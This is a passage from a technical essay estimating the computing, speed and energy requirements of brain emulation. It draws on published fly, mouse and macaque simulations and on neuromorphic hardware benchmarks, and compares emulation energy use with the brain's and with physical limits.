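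In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues published a spiking model of the whole fly brain. Its connections come from FlyWire, a wiring diagram of an adult female fly's brain, so unlike the human-scale networks, it has the wiring of a real animal. Each neuron is modeled as a leaky integrate-and-fire point. The number of synapses between two neurons sets the strength of their connection, and the neurotransmitter the sending neuron probably uses determines whether the connection excites or inhibits.

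Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, report that models of this kind correctly predicted neural responses and the functions of circuits for feeding and grooming. This is the best evidence so far that a model with only wiring and simple neurons can predict a lot about how a brain works. But feeding and grooming depend on fairly direct paths from the senses to the muscles, and predicting those correctly doesn't show that the model would reproduce a fly's memories or changes of mood. The model also falls short of Zanichelli and colleagues' minimum for an emulation, if only because its neurons have no compartments.

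Hardware does not limit the emulation of a fly brain. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that both the worm and the fly fit on one modern GPU. Under the reference case's assumptions, a fly brain needs about 6 × 10⁹ FLOP/s, and an H100 running at only 1% of its peak would provide more than a thousand times that. At that speed, it could update all 50 million synapses at every 0.1 ms step, which would take 5 × 10¹² FLOP/s.

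### The mouse cortex on Fugaku

A mouse brain is large enough that a detailed model needs a supercomputer. In November 2025, Rin Kuriyama, Kaaya Akira and colleagues presented a simulation of the whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer with 158,976 nodes. The model has 9 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions, according to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations is Changing How We Study the Brain* (2025).

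The team based its neurons on the Allen Cell Types Database and its connections on the Allen Connectivity Atlas. The atlas shows which regions send fibres to which others, but not which individual neurons connect, so the model does not reproduce the wiring of any particular mouse.

Anton Arkhipov, one of the project's leaders and an author of the 2025 emulation report, told GeekWire that each neuron is a tree of hundreds of compartments. The *Publication* page of Neulite, the simulation program, describes the neurons as "perisomatic", which means that only the cell body has active ion channels and the branches conduct current passively. The model can therefore capture how signals fade and combine along a branch, but not spikes that the branch's own ion channels produce.

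Feng and colleagues report that the run used 145,728 nodes and reached an estimated 7.31 petaFLOP/s, about 1.8% of what the same share of Fugaku achieves on the standard benchmark. CerebroSim, which uses point neurons, reached 1.1% of peak, a stricter measure than the benchmark. The difference in processor use is smaller than might be expected between detailed and point neurons.

Simulating one second took no more than 32 seconds. Arkhipov called this impressive for a model that large and complex, since very detailed simulations are often thousands of times slower than real time. The speed came from running a fairly small network on a very large machine. Each node had only about 62 neurons, and at 25 bytes each, the 26 billion synapses would take 0.65 TB, which a few dozen nodes could hold. The team needed the rest of the nodes for speed, unlike in the human-scale runs, which needed many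 nodes just to have enough memory.

If the 7.31 petaFLOP/s and the 32 seconds describe the same run, one simulated second took about 2.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or 26 billion per neuron. That is 6,500 times the 4 million in the five-compartment scenario and about 70 times what 300 Hodgkin-Huxley compartments should need by Izhikevich's count, even though most compartments in this simulation have no active channels. Some of the excess may come from synapses, shorter time steps or redundant work. But Cremonesi and Schürmann counted 8.5 billion FLOP per neuron for another detailed model, so simple counts per compartment seem to be a poor guide to how much computation such programs do.

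The model also lacks many parts of a mouse brain. The cortex has only about a seventh of the animal's 70 million neurons, and the model has no plasticity, no neuromodulators and only a crude representation of the senses. Arkhipov himself stressed that running a model on a supercomputer "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate".

He also said that a simulation of a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit on the full machine. Each node would hold about 38,000 neurons, roughly 600 times as many as in the mouse run. If computing time grew in proportion, though, one simulated second would take more than five hours.

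### The macaque visual cortex

A simpler model of part of a macaque's cortex already runs on a small cluster. It represents each of 32 areas involved in vision by a patch of one square millimetre with the full thickness of the cortex. Together, the patches contain 4.13 million point neurons and 24.2 billion synapses, at natural densities.

Golosio and colleagues ran the model on 32 V100 GPUs, one for each area. Over ten runs with different random seeds, simulating one second of activity took 15.0 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.7. The time varied partly because the network's activity, meant to resemble that of a lightly anaesthetised monkey at rest, rises and falls unpredictably. Building the network took another 55 seconds, down from 686 with the previous version of the program.

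The model also fits on eight newer GPUs with 64 GB each. That is at most 21 bytes of memory per synapse, slightly less than in the reference case.

A whole macaque brain has roughly 540 to 1,900 times as many synapses as this model. Simulating it with point neurons at the same speed would take about 17,000 to 60,000 V100s, if the program lost no more efficiency as the network grew. The lower end is close to the 14,012 GPUs that the Digital Brain used for a human-scale network with far fewer synapses per neuron.

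### What extra detail in the neurons costs

The mouse and macaque models have nearly the same number of synapses, so comparing them gives a rough idea of how much the detail in the neurons adds to the computing resources needed.

| | Macaque visual cortex | Mouse cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 4.13 million | 9 million |
| Synapses | 24.2 billion | 26 billion |
| Neuron model | Point neurons | Hundreds of compartments each |
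| Machine | 32 V100 GPUs | 145,728 Fugaku nodes |
| Seconds per simulated second | 15 | Up to 32 |
| Machine time per simulated second | 0.13 GPU-hours | 1,300 node-hours |

The mouse run took almost 10,000 times as much machine time. A Fugaku node and a V100 both read about a terabyte per second from memory, so the factor is also about 10,000 when measured by memory bandwidth. It is roughly 2,000 to 4,000 when measured by arithmetic speed, because a V100 does arithmetic faster than a Fugaku node.

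Only part of this difference is due to the compartments. The mouse model has twice as many neurons, and its program probably spent much of its time on communication between nodes because each node held so few neurons. Running the same simulation on fewer nodes would have been slower but might have taken fewer node-hours. The two programs and the firing rates also differ.

The number of neurons cannot explain why the mouse model needed so much computing. Lu and colleagues list an older simulation by IBM's C2 program with 8 million simple neurons and 6,300 synapses per neuron, or about 50 billion synapses in total. It had about as many neurons as the mouse model and twice as many synapses, but it ran on 4,096 processors of a Blue Gene/L, a supercomputer from the 2000s that was far smaller than Fugaku.

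The number of synapses is therefore a good guide to how much computing a simulation needs only when the models being compared have equally detailed neurons. Memory depends less on neuron detail. If each of the 9 million neurons had 300 compartments of 100 bytes, the compartments would take 0.27 TB, compared with 0.65 TB for the synapses. Adding them would raise the memory requirement by about 40% and the computing by a factor in the thousands.

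### What an animal emulation could settle

Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to study small animals to find out which details an emulation needs. The next table scales the roadmap's levels to fly and mouse brains. Level 4 uses the reference case's assumptions, level 5 gives each synapse one Hodgkin-Huxley compartment, and levels 6 and 7 scale with brain volume.

| Level | Fly (FLOP/s) | Mouse (FLOP/s) | Human (FLOP/s) |
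|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Spiking neurons | 6 × 10⁹ | 5 × 10¹² | 4.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 6 × 10¹³ | 2.6 × 10¹⁷ | 10²¹ |
| 6. Metabolites | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 3 × 10²¹ | 10²⁵ |
| 7. Proteins | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 3 × 10²² | 10²⁶ |

Existing machines could run a fly brain emulation at all four levels. At 1 to 2% of El Capitan's benchmark speed, a level 6 emulation would run roughly 10 to 15 times slower than real time, and a level 7 emulation 100 to 150 times slower. Simulating a minute of a fly's life would therefore take at most a few hours. Researchers could then carry out Sandberg and Bostrom's gold-standard comparison on a whole animal, if they had the data to build the detailed version.

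They also need a test that can distinguish between levels of detail. In ZAPBench, an existing benchmark, a model receives 10 seconds of recorded activity from more than 70,000 zebrafish neurons and has to predict the next 30 seconds. But the recordings are sampled only about once per second, so a model could score well with the wrong spike times. Anthony Zador and colleagues have proposed testing behaviour instead, by checking whether a virtual animal explores, learns and reacts to threats as a real one does. A simulation could pass that test too, even if it worked completely differently from a real brain. The stimulation experiments that Zanichelli and colleagues recommend would be more informative, because the model would have to be right about what causes what.

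Fly emulations would be better evidence of what a human emulation needs than of what it can leave out. If a fly emulation failed without a chemical process that human neurons also have, a human emulation would probably need that process too. If the fly emulation worked without it, the process might still matter in a human brain, where neurons have larger and more elaborate branches and memories can last for decades.

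A mouse would be a closer guide to the human cortex than a fly, and at level 5 it needs about as much computing as a fly at level 6. At level 6, a whole mouse brain would need about 1,800 machines like El Capitan, even if they ran at full benchmark speed. Simulating a smaller piece is more realistic. The Allen Institute mentions an existing model of a column of mouse visual cortex, which has 230,000 neurons. Simulating the chemistry of such a column, about two cubic millimetres of tissue, at level 6 would take about eight El Capitans in real time. A single El Capitan could run the simulation at about an eighth of real speed.

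## How fast can an emulation run?

At a real-time factor of 10, an emulation would take ten hours to simulate one hour of a person's life. At a factor of 0.1, it would run ten times as fast as real time.

Sandberg and Bostrom count an emulation as successful even if it runs faster or slower than the original. An emulation with a simulated body and surroundings could not tell how fast it was running, as long as the body and surroundings sped up or slowed down by the same factor. Simulating them adds a modest amount of computing, about 500 teraFLOP/s in real time and 500 petaFLOP/s at 1,000 times real speed.

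Running in real time matters when an emulation interacts with the outside world. *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density* (Kurth, Senk and colleagues, 2021) gives robotics as an example. Conversation is another, since a person's one-second pause would last almost 17 minutes for an emulation running at 1,000 times real speed. Kurth and colleagues want simulations faster than real time for research on learning and development, which take hours or days.

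A robot's controller also has to finish every time step on schedule, so a good average speed is not enough. *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2019) reports that the SpiNNaker machine did this for ten seconds of activity in a test network, completing each 0.1 ms step in 0.1 ms of real time. When too many spikes arrived at once, a processor discarded the excess and went on to the next step.

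### The limit set by signal delays

Chips that simulate different parts of a brain have to exchange spikes at least once every d of simulated time, where d is the shortest signal delay between those parts. If an exchange takes time t, the simulation can run at no more than d/t times real speed. With a delay of 0.1 ms and an exchange of 20 microseconds, the limit is 5 times real speed. Any time the chips spend computing without communicating lowers the limit further.

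| Shortest delay between chips | Limit if an exchange takes 1.07 µs | 20 µs | 100 µs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 ms | 93 times real speed | 5 | 1 |
| 1 ms | 930 | 50 | 10 |
| 10 ms | 9,300 | 500 | 100 |

Feng and colleagues report a latency of 1.07 microseconds for a single hop on LineShine. An exchange across thousands of nodes takes longer because each chip sends many messages. In the reference case, each of the 31,000 chips receives about 1.2 megabytes of spikes per 0.1 ms step, which takes 6 microseconds over a connection as fast as a LineShine node's. If the program bundles the spikes and sends them in two stages, the transfers take about 12 microseconds and the two hops add 2 more. This total of about 14 microseconds per step limits the emulation to about 7 times real speed, even with no other delays.

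In practice, messages delay one another. *A Low-latency Communication Design for Brain Simulations* (2022) names congestion from heavy, uneven spike traffic as a main cause of latency. Human-scale runs are still far too slow for the fixed latency to matter much. The Digital Brain took at least 65 seconds to simulate one second in 1 ms steps, so each step took at least 65 ms, more than 3,000 times as long as a 20-microsecond exchange.

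Longer delays between neurons raise the limit. According to *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck* (2021), these delays range from less than 0.1 ms to more than 10 ms, depending on the distance between the neurons. If the program places neighbouring neurons on the same chip or on adjacent ones, only adjacent chips need to exchange spikes at every step, and distant chips can exchange them less often.

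Using fewer chips also helps, because each exchange then involves fewer messages. Shorter cables help less with present hardware. At half the speed of light, a signal travels 160 metres in 1.07 microseconds, so most of a hop's latency within a machine hall probably comes from switches and network cards.

### The fastest runs of a standard test network

Researchers usually test the speed of spiking simulations on the cortical microcircuit, a model of a patch of cortex that they also use to check accuracy. Its 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses can fit on one or a few chips. The table shows the fastest full-size runs on each kind of hardware, as listed in *Constructive community race* and *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026).

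| Hardware | Year | Machine | Speed (times real speed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker | 2019 | 12 boards | 1.0 |
| Ordinary processors (CPUs) | 2022 | 2 nodes with 128 cores each | 1.9 |
| GPU | 2023 | 1 RTX 4090 | 3.7 |
| FPGAs | 2023 | 35 boards | 20 |
| IPUs | 2026 | 4 chips | 22.7 |

An FPGA is a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured for a particular task, and the IPU is an AI chip made by Graphcore. Each IPU has 1,472 cores, each with 624 kilobytes of memory beside it, so the simulation never waits for memory outside the chip. Schöfmann and colleagues also divided the neurons into groups and gave each core only the synapses that run from one group to another, which reduced the number of spikes each core had to look up.

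Each step of 0.1 ms of simulated time took 4.4 microseconds. Delivering spikes took the most time and updating neurons the least. On average, a processing thread had 2.7 active synapses to handle per step, but the other threads had to wait for the busiest one, which had several times as many. Using eight IPUs instead of four lowered the speed to at most 15.6 times real speed.

The runs are not perfectly comparable. Some feed the network a constant current instead of random outside spikes. *Fast Algorithms for Spiking Neural Network Simulation with FPGAs* (2024) notes that such spikes can take a lot of computation to simulate. The IPU timing excludes the time spent copying spikes off the chips. The benchmark's synapses are also fixed, so these speeds do not show how fast a network could run while learning.

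Researchers in the field are aiming for 100 times real speed, which leaves one microsecond per step. *Constructive community race* gives latencies of 5 microseconds for older InfiniBand networks and about 0.5 for modern ones. GPUs are also limited by the time it takes to start programs on them. GeNN, the program behind the GPU record, starts four small programs on the GPU at every step, and each start takes at least 2.5 microseconds, which alone limits it to about 10 times real speed. According to the review, 100 times is plausible for designs like SpiNNaker and the FPGA machines if their makers use smaller transistors.

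BrainScaleS, a German machine, runs at 10,000 times real speed. It has an analogue circuit for each neuron, and the circuit's voltage changes like the neuron's, only faster. So far, only a reduced version of the microcircuit fits on it. *BrainScaleS Large Scale Spike Communication using Extoll* (Thommes, Buwen and colleagues, 2021) proposes linking several of the machine's wafer-sized modules to run larger networks such as the full microcircuit. At 10,000 times real speed, however, a latency of 1.07 microseconds corresponds to 10.7 ms of brain time, which exceeds the longest delay that Schöfmann and colleagues allow for in the microcircuit, 6 ms.

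Reaching the IPU record with a whole brain would also be hard. At the same number of synapses per chip, the reference case would need 1.3 million IPUs, about 43 times the number of 80 GB chips that could hold it. Exchanging spikes among that many chips would take far longer than among four.

### Does cost rise in proportion to speed?

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) argues that the cost of running an emulation is probably proportional to its speed, from at least a million times slower than human speed to at least a million times faster. He bases this on the brain's parallelism (chapter *Scales*). If many parts of a brain can run side by side, an emulation can run faster by using more hardware instead of faster hardware.

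At human speed and below, storage determines how many chips the reference case needs. Its synapses fill 31,000 chips, but running them in real time requires the bandwidth of at most about 5,700. Running the emulation more slowly therefore saves no chips, and each hour of the emulated person's experience (a subjective hour) occupies the machine for longer.

| Speed (times real speed) | Chips | Chip-hours per subjective hour |
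|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 31,000 | 31 million |
| 0.1 | 31,000 | 310,000 |
| 1 | 31,000 | 31,000 |
| 5 | 31,000 | 6,200 |
| 50 | 285,000 | 5,700 |
| 1,000 | 5.7 million | 5,700 |

An emulation can speed up without extra chips until synapse traffic fills the available bandwidth, at about 5.4 times real speed. Above that speed, the number of chips needed rises in proportion to speed, as Hanson expects. But the last two rows don't account for latency. If an exchange takes 20 microseconds and the shortest delay is 0.1 ms, the emulation can't run faster than 5 times real speed, however many chips it has, so it never reaches the range where Hanson's rule holds.

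The free speed-up could also be smaller. The table assumes that neuron data stays in each chip's cache. If the program has to read it from main memory at every step, memory bandwidth limits the emulation to about real time.

In measured runs, speed has only sometimes risen roughly in proportion to the amount of hardware. In 2018, NEST simulated the microcircuit only 1.9 times faster on twelve nodes than on three. On newer processors, two nodes were 1.3 times faster than one. Doubling the number of IPUs made the simulation slower and almost tripled the chip time per simulated second. These networks are tiny, so adding hardware soon leaves each processor with too little work. CerebroSim's whole-brain network sped up nearly in proportion, running 3.8 times faster on four times as many nodes.

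### Running slower than life

*Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace, 2015) explains how Hanson accounts for memory when estimating the slowest sensible speed for an emulation. Halving an emulation's speed halves the computing hardware it needs but not the memory, so slowing down stops being worthwhile once memory is the main cost. Hanson used estimates of the brain's computing and storage to put the slowest sensible speed between a hundred-trillionth and a millionth of human speed, with a middle estimate of one ten-billionth.

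A slow emulation would not need 31,000 chips if it kept its synapses on cheaper storage. The 2.5 petabytes of synapses would fit on 250 solid-state drives, assuming each drive holds 10 terabytes and reads 7 gigabytes per second. If the program stored each neuron's outgoing synapses together, it could read them fast enough to run the emulation at up to about 1/1,400 of real speed. The neurons and their pending inputs would take a few hundred chips.

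Emulations could also take turns on one fast machine. If a thousand of them each ran for one day in every thousand, each would average a thousandth of real speed. Loading the synapses from 250 drives takes about 24 minutes, less than 2% of a day. An emulation that learned would also have to save its changed synapses, which might double the time. The cost of running each emulation would then be roughly proportional to its average speed, but nobody could talk to it on the other 999 days.

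Storage still sets a lower limit. If a drive costs a thirtieth as much as a chip, 250 drives cost about as much as 8 chips. An emulation's storage would then cost more than its share of the 31,000 chips at average speeds below about 1/3,700 of real speed. That threshold is far above the top of Hanson's range.

More detailed models come closer to Hanson's estimates because they need more computing per stored byte. A level 6 emulation would need about 20 billion chips for the arithmetic by the roadmap's figures, if each chip sustains half its peak speed. Storing the model would cost as much as about 3,300 chips at the same relative prices. Slowing the emulation down would save money until it ran at about one six-millionth of real speed, which is within Hanson's range.

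### A million times faster

To support million-fold speeds, *Scales* compares how fast signals travel in nerve fibres and on circuit boards. Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, while signals on circuit boards travel at about half the speed of light, or roughly one million to 300 million times faster. If signal travel were the only limit, an emulation on a brain-sized machine could therefore run at least a million times faster than the brain.

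The limit is inversely proportional to the machine's width. A hall of chips 30 metres across is about 200 times as wide as a brain, so its limit is about 5,000 times real speed for the fastest fibres. A brain-sized machine would have to fit the bandwidth for an accelerated emulation into much less space. At a million times real speed, synapse traffic in the reference case would use the memory bandwidth of 5.7 billion of today's 80 GB chips.

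The second comparison is between neurons, which usually take at least 20 ms to react, and the fastest circuits, which switch in 1.5 trillionths of a second. If a program could compute a neuron's firing in 10,000 switching cycles, the emulation would run about a million times faster than real time. But a model with 0.1 ms steps has to update the neuron 200 times in 20 ms. To reach that speed, it would have only 50 cycles per update to read memory, do the arithmetic and deliver spikes.

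Ordinary chips are far slower than those circuits. At a million times real speed, each 0.1 ms step would have to finish in 0.1 nanoseconds, less than a fifth of one clock cycle on the IPU. An IPU core takes six cycles, or 3.2 nanoseconds, to read from its own memory. If each step had to wait for just one such read, the emulation could run at most about 31,000 times real speed.

Analogue circuits avoid many of these memory reads, but they need a lot of hardware. According to Schöfmann and colleagues, each chip in the newer BrainScaleS-2 system has 131,072 synapses, so the reference case would need about 760 million chips.

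*Scales* makes its own estimate conditional on energy and cooling being cheap enough for such fast circuits to be profitable. Hanson expects a typical em to run at about 1,000 times human speed, and calculates that two such ems would have to be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality. With 0.1 ms delays between chips, even this speed would require spike exchanges to finish in 0.1 microseconds, about a tenth of the time a single hop takes on LineShine.

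## How much energy would an emulation use, compared with a brain?

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. The 31,000 chips that could hold the reference case would draw 20 to 30 megawatts, roughly a million times as much, and would use very little of that power for arithmetic.

### The brain's energy budget

The brain uses much of its energy to pump ions across cell membranes. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, cites a budget in which maintaining the resting voltage of neurons takes 28% of the brain's energy, and maintaining that of glia takes 10%. Spikes take 13%, and releasing and recycling transmitters takes about 1%. These add up to about half. Much of the rest probably goes into pumping out the ions that enter a neuron at each synaptic event. *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma* describes this pumping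 as the main use of energy in synaptic transmission.

Researchers compare brains with machines by dividing energy use by the number of synaptic events. In the reference case, 20 watts and 10¹⁴ events per second give 200 femtojoules per event (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules). The figure falls to 50 femtojoules at 4 spikes per second, and to 20 femtojoules with 10¹⁵ synapses firing once per second.

Van Albada, Rowley and colleagues (2018), in *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker*, calculate that the cortex uses 19 femtojoules per synaptic event if its neurons average 4 spikes per second, and 760 if they average 0.1. They include the lower rate because common recording methods may miss neurons that rarely fire. The higher rate may be too high for a whole-brain average, since Sandberg reports that more than 3.1 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy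 than the brain has.

These figures include the energy the brain uses for upkeep in the energy of its synaptic events. Karlheinz Meier, whose estimate Sandberg also reports, gave separate figures of 10⁻¹⁰ joules for a spike and 10 femtojoules for a synaptic transmission. With 100 billion neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses, each active once per second, spikes and synaptic transmissions would each use about 10 watts.

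### What measured simulations use

The best energy measurements come from simulations of the cortical microcircuit, which researchers also use for speed tests. The network produces about 9.6 billion synaptic events in ten simulated seconds.

In 2018, van Albada and colleagues measured 5.8 microjoules per event for the simulator NEST on ordinary processors and 5.9 for SpiNNaker. The NEST figure covers the computing nodes and their fast network switch. Without the switch, the best result was 4.4 microjoules. The SpiNNaker figure comes from a meter at the wall socket, and about half the power went to the rack's power supply, fans and network switch. Neither figure includes the energy used to cool the room or to build the simulated network before the run. For NEST, building the simulated network took about as much energy as simulating ten seconds of activity.

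SpiNNaker's designers aimed for low power, and earlier tests used only 0.02 to 0.11 microjoules per event, but with longer time steps and fewer synapses per neuron. The microcircuit ran 20 times slower than real time and was spread thinly over six boards, so the boards' fixed power was divided among few events.

The next table adds later results from *Constructive community race* and Schöfmann and colleagues. The power column is the energy per event multiplied by the number of events per second of computing. The last column assumes that the reference case would use the same energy per event.

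| Run | Energy per event (nanojoules) | Power during the run | What the figure covers | Reference case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEST, 3 nodes, 2018 | 5,800 | 1,200 W | Nodes and network switch | 580 MW |
| SpiNNaker, 2018 | 5,900 | 280 W | Rack, at the wall socket | 590 MW |
| SpiNNaker, 2019 | 600 | 580 W | Not listed | 60 MW |
| NEST, 1 node, 2022 | 330 | 470 W | Not listed | 33 MW |
| 1 GPU (RTX 4090), 2023 | 74 | 260 W | Not listed | 7.4 MW |
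| 35 FPGA boards, 2023 | 48 | 920 W | Boards and external memory | 4.8 MW |
| 1 FPGA, 2024 | 21 | 25 W | Not listed | 2.1 MW |
| 4 IPUs, 2026 | 13 | 290 W | The chips only | 1.3 MW |

(*Constructive community race* lists 4.4 microjoules for SpiNNaker in 2018, but in the original paper that is the NEST figure without the switch.)

Energy per event fell more than 400-fold between 2018 and 2026. Most of the machines drew between 250 and 1,200 watts, so they saved energy mainly by finishing sooner. The single FPGA is an exception, as it drew only about 25 watts while running slightly faster than real time.

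This makes the last column too optimistic for an emulation that runs in real time. The IPUs used 13 nanojoules per event while running 22.7 times faster than real time. The reference case would need 1.3 million IPUs, which would draw 96 megawatts in total at any speed if each still drew 72 watts. In real time, that is 960 nanojoules per event.

Van Albada and colleagues estimated that their machines were seven to nine orders of magnitude less energy-efficient than the cortex. By the same estimates for the cortex, the IPU was four to six orders of magnitude less efficient, although this figure excludes the energy used by the host computer and other equipment.

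### The reference case and existing supercomputers

According to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), an H100 can do up to 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule in 16-bit arithmetic. At its peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it would therefore draw roughly 700 watts. The 31,000 chips in the reference case would draw 22 megawatts, or about 30 megawatts if host processors, networking and cooling add 40%.

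The emulation would use 22 to 30 megawatt-hours in one hour, while a brain uses about 14 megawatt-hours in 80 years. The estimate for the emulation may be too high, because lightly used chips draw less than their maximum power. Running the emulation at five times real speed on the same chips would cut the energy per subjective hour to about a fifth, if the chips' power draw stayed the same.

A few supercomputers already draw this much power. El Capitan and Fugaku each draw about 30 megawatts, and LineShine draws 42.2, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1*. CerebroSim used 81% of LineShine's nodes, which would draw about 34 megawatts if power is proportional to the number of nodes. At that power, the main phase of its human-scale run, which took about 2,900 seconds, used roughly 28 megawatt-hours, as much as a brain uses in 160 years.

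LineShine does 52 billion operations per joule on the standard benchmark, but CerebroSim achieved only about 0.7 billion if the nodes drew their full share of power. LineShine is similarly slow on HPCG, a benchmark that depends heavily on memory access. TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) lists the whole machine at 22 petaFLOP/s on HPCG, about 1% of its speed on the standard benchmark.

Simulating neurons in more detail widens the energy gap with biology. The mouse cortex simulation used 92% of Fugaku for up to 32 seconds per simulated second, consuming up to about 240 kilowatt-hours. Van Albada and colleagues give 0.3 watts per billion neurons for mammals, half of it for the cortex, so a real mouse cortex runs on about 0.01 watts. The simulation used up to 80 billion times as much energy for one second of activity.

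### Where the gap comes from

Adding two 32-bit numbers may take about 20 femtojoules, while fetching them from memory can take 1.3 nanojoules, according to figures cited in *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*. Ten such additions take 200 femtojoules, as much as the brain uses per event in the reference case. Reading a 25-byte synapse record takes about 4 nanojoules, and reading a 64-byte cache line takes about 10 nanojoules, at the same energy per byte as that fetch.

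| What the estimate counts | Power | Compared with a brain |
|---|---|---|
| All operations, as bare 32-bit additions | 88 W | 4 times |
| All operations, at the H100's peak efficiency | 3.1 kW | 160 times |
| Reading synapse records from memory | 0.4 to 1 MW | 20,000 to 50,000 times |
| 31,000 H100s at full power | 22 MW | 1.1 million times |

The H100 needs more energy than the additions alone because it also has to fetch instructions and move numbers around the chip, and because multiplications take more energy than additions. Memory accounts for most of the remaining gap. Nearly all of the 31,000 chips are needed only to store synapses, and they draw power even when idle, partly because their memory loses its contents unless they keep refreshing it. The brain also uses energy for upkeep, but maintaining resting voltages takes only 38% of the energy it uses.

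Digital operations may use more energy than they need to, because programs often calculate with 32-bit numbers while a synapse's strength may carry only 2 to 5 bits of information. A multiplier's energy use rises roughly with the square of the number of bits, so using 8 bits instead of 32 could cut it about 16-fold. For the reference case, however, this would save at most a few kilowatts. Shorter numbers would help more by reducing the memory needed for each synapse.

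### What specialised chips could save

Placing memory next to the processing cores saves much of the energy for moving data. The 35 FPGA boards in the table had to keep their synapses in separate memory chips. *neuroAIx-Framework* explains that the 2.1 gigabytes of synapse data is far too large for the memory on the FPGAs. The IPUs kept everything on the chip and used 3.6 times less energy per event, although part of that difference arises because their figure leaves out the boards. But on-chip memory holds so little that emulating a brain would take far more chips, each drawing power.

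Better software and smaller transistors would also reduce energy use. *GPUs Outperform Current HPC and Neuromorphic Solutions* suggests that better software alone might bring SpiNNaker close to 110 nanojoules per event on the microcircuit. The target for SpiNNaker's successor is another tenfold improvement, which would bring it to about 11 nanojoules, close to the IPU result.

Analogue chips such as BrainScaleS avoid doing digital arithmetic for each neuron. *Demonstrating the Advantages of Analog Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware* (2024) reports more synaptic events per second than any earlier system achieved on a network as complex as the microcircuit. High speed also spreads the machine's fixed power use over more events. However, users have to fit each new network to the hardware.

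A real-time emulation would save the most energy by using memory that draws almost no power when idle. Flash memory keeps its contents without power, but it is slow to write and wears out, so it suits fixed synapses better than synapses that change with learning. Even if idle memory and chips drew no power, reading the synapses in the reference case would still take 0.4 to 1 megawatt, unless the memory was also much closer to the processors.

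### Does physics forbid it?

Sandberg wrote his 2016 paper partly in reply to the physicist Lawrence Krauss. Krauss had claimed that a computer with the human mind's capability would need over 10 terawatts, and that matching the brain's efficiency would take about 120 years. Sandberg divided 10 terawatts by 25 nanojoules per operation, his average for the world's computers, and got 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second, which is more than most estimates for the brain.

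His average seems too high, because it appears to count all the world's electricity as computing. His earlier blog post, *Energy requirements of the singularity*, puts computing's share at only about one part in 22. Correcting this strengthens his reply, since 10 terawatts would then power even more operations. He also points out that choosing a number of operations and converting it to energy "will give you any answer you want".

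Landauer's principle sets a firmer limit, which is that erasing one bit takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) notes that this original formula applies to a simple case. At body temperature, the formula gives 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Sandberg uses 1.3 × 10⁻²¹, which seems to be a mistake. With the corrected value, 20 watts could power up to 6.7 × 10²¹ erasures per second, or about 8 million per synapse using his figure of 8 × 10¹⁴ synapses.

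If every synapse needed its own Hodgkin-Huxley compartment, and each compartment took 1.2 million operations per second, a 20-watt computer could erase only about seven bits per operation, even at the physical limit of energy efficiency. Sandberg concludes that synapses are fairly efficient computers.

He does not estimate the energy for each of the roadmap's levels. The last column below applies the same reasoning to them, assuming that each operation erases one 32-bit number at body temperature.

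| Model | FLOP/s | Power at the H100's peak efficiency | Minimum power by Landauer's principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference case | 4.4 × 10¹⁵ | 3.1 kW | 0.0004 W |
| Level 4, highest estimate | 10¹⁹ | 7 MW | 1 W |
| Level 5 | 10²¹ | 700 MW | 95 W |
| Level 6 | 10²⁵ | 7 TW | 0.95 MW |
| Level 7 | 10²⁶ | 70 TW | 9.5 MW |
| Level 9 | 10³⁰ | 7 × 10¹⁷ W | 95 GW |

A point-neuron emulation is therefore well within physical limits. With ordinary computing, a level 5 emulation could not match the brain's 20 watts, but it could come within a factor of five. A level 6 emulation on today's chips would need almost three times the world's average electricity output in 2015, which was about 2.5 terawatts.

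Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle go below these limits. Sandberg notes that it would still have to erase bits to correct errors. Cooling the computer from 300 to 3 kelvin would lower the limits only a hundredfold, and the cooling would take energy.

Sandberg also calculates a minimum power that does not depend on how a computer represents the brain. A chaotic network gradually loses information about its earlier state, and in one simple neuron model the loss is about one bit per spike. For 100 billion spikes per second, the corrected Landauer limit gives 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ watts, which he calls a very weak bound.

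Real hardware also has to send signals along wires. The forum post *Brain Efficiency* argues that wiring dominates the energy use of both brains and chips, and that ordinary wires have their own minimum energy loss. If so, the practical minimum energy use is much higher than the table suggests. A reply, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, disputes the post's conclusion that the brain is near its limit.

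Sandberg concludes that the brain's energy use gives no good reason to think artificial intelligence impossible, because an AI might work with high-level representations instead of billions of neural firings. An emulation can't replace the firings in this way. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014), most simulated scenarios needed far more power than a brain, and some needed more than the world's electricity production. He thought energy requirements might well constrain emulation in the medium term. Stiefel and Coggan, in *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that the energy use of present-day semiconductors will prevent superintelligence. Their argument would not rule out emulation on much more efficient hardware.

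### How long could better chips take to close the gap?

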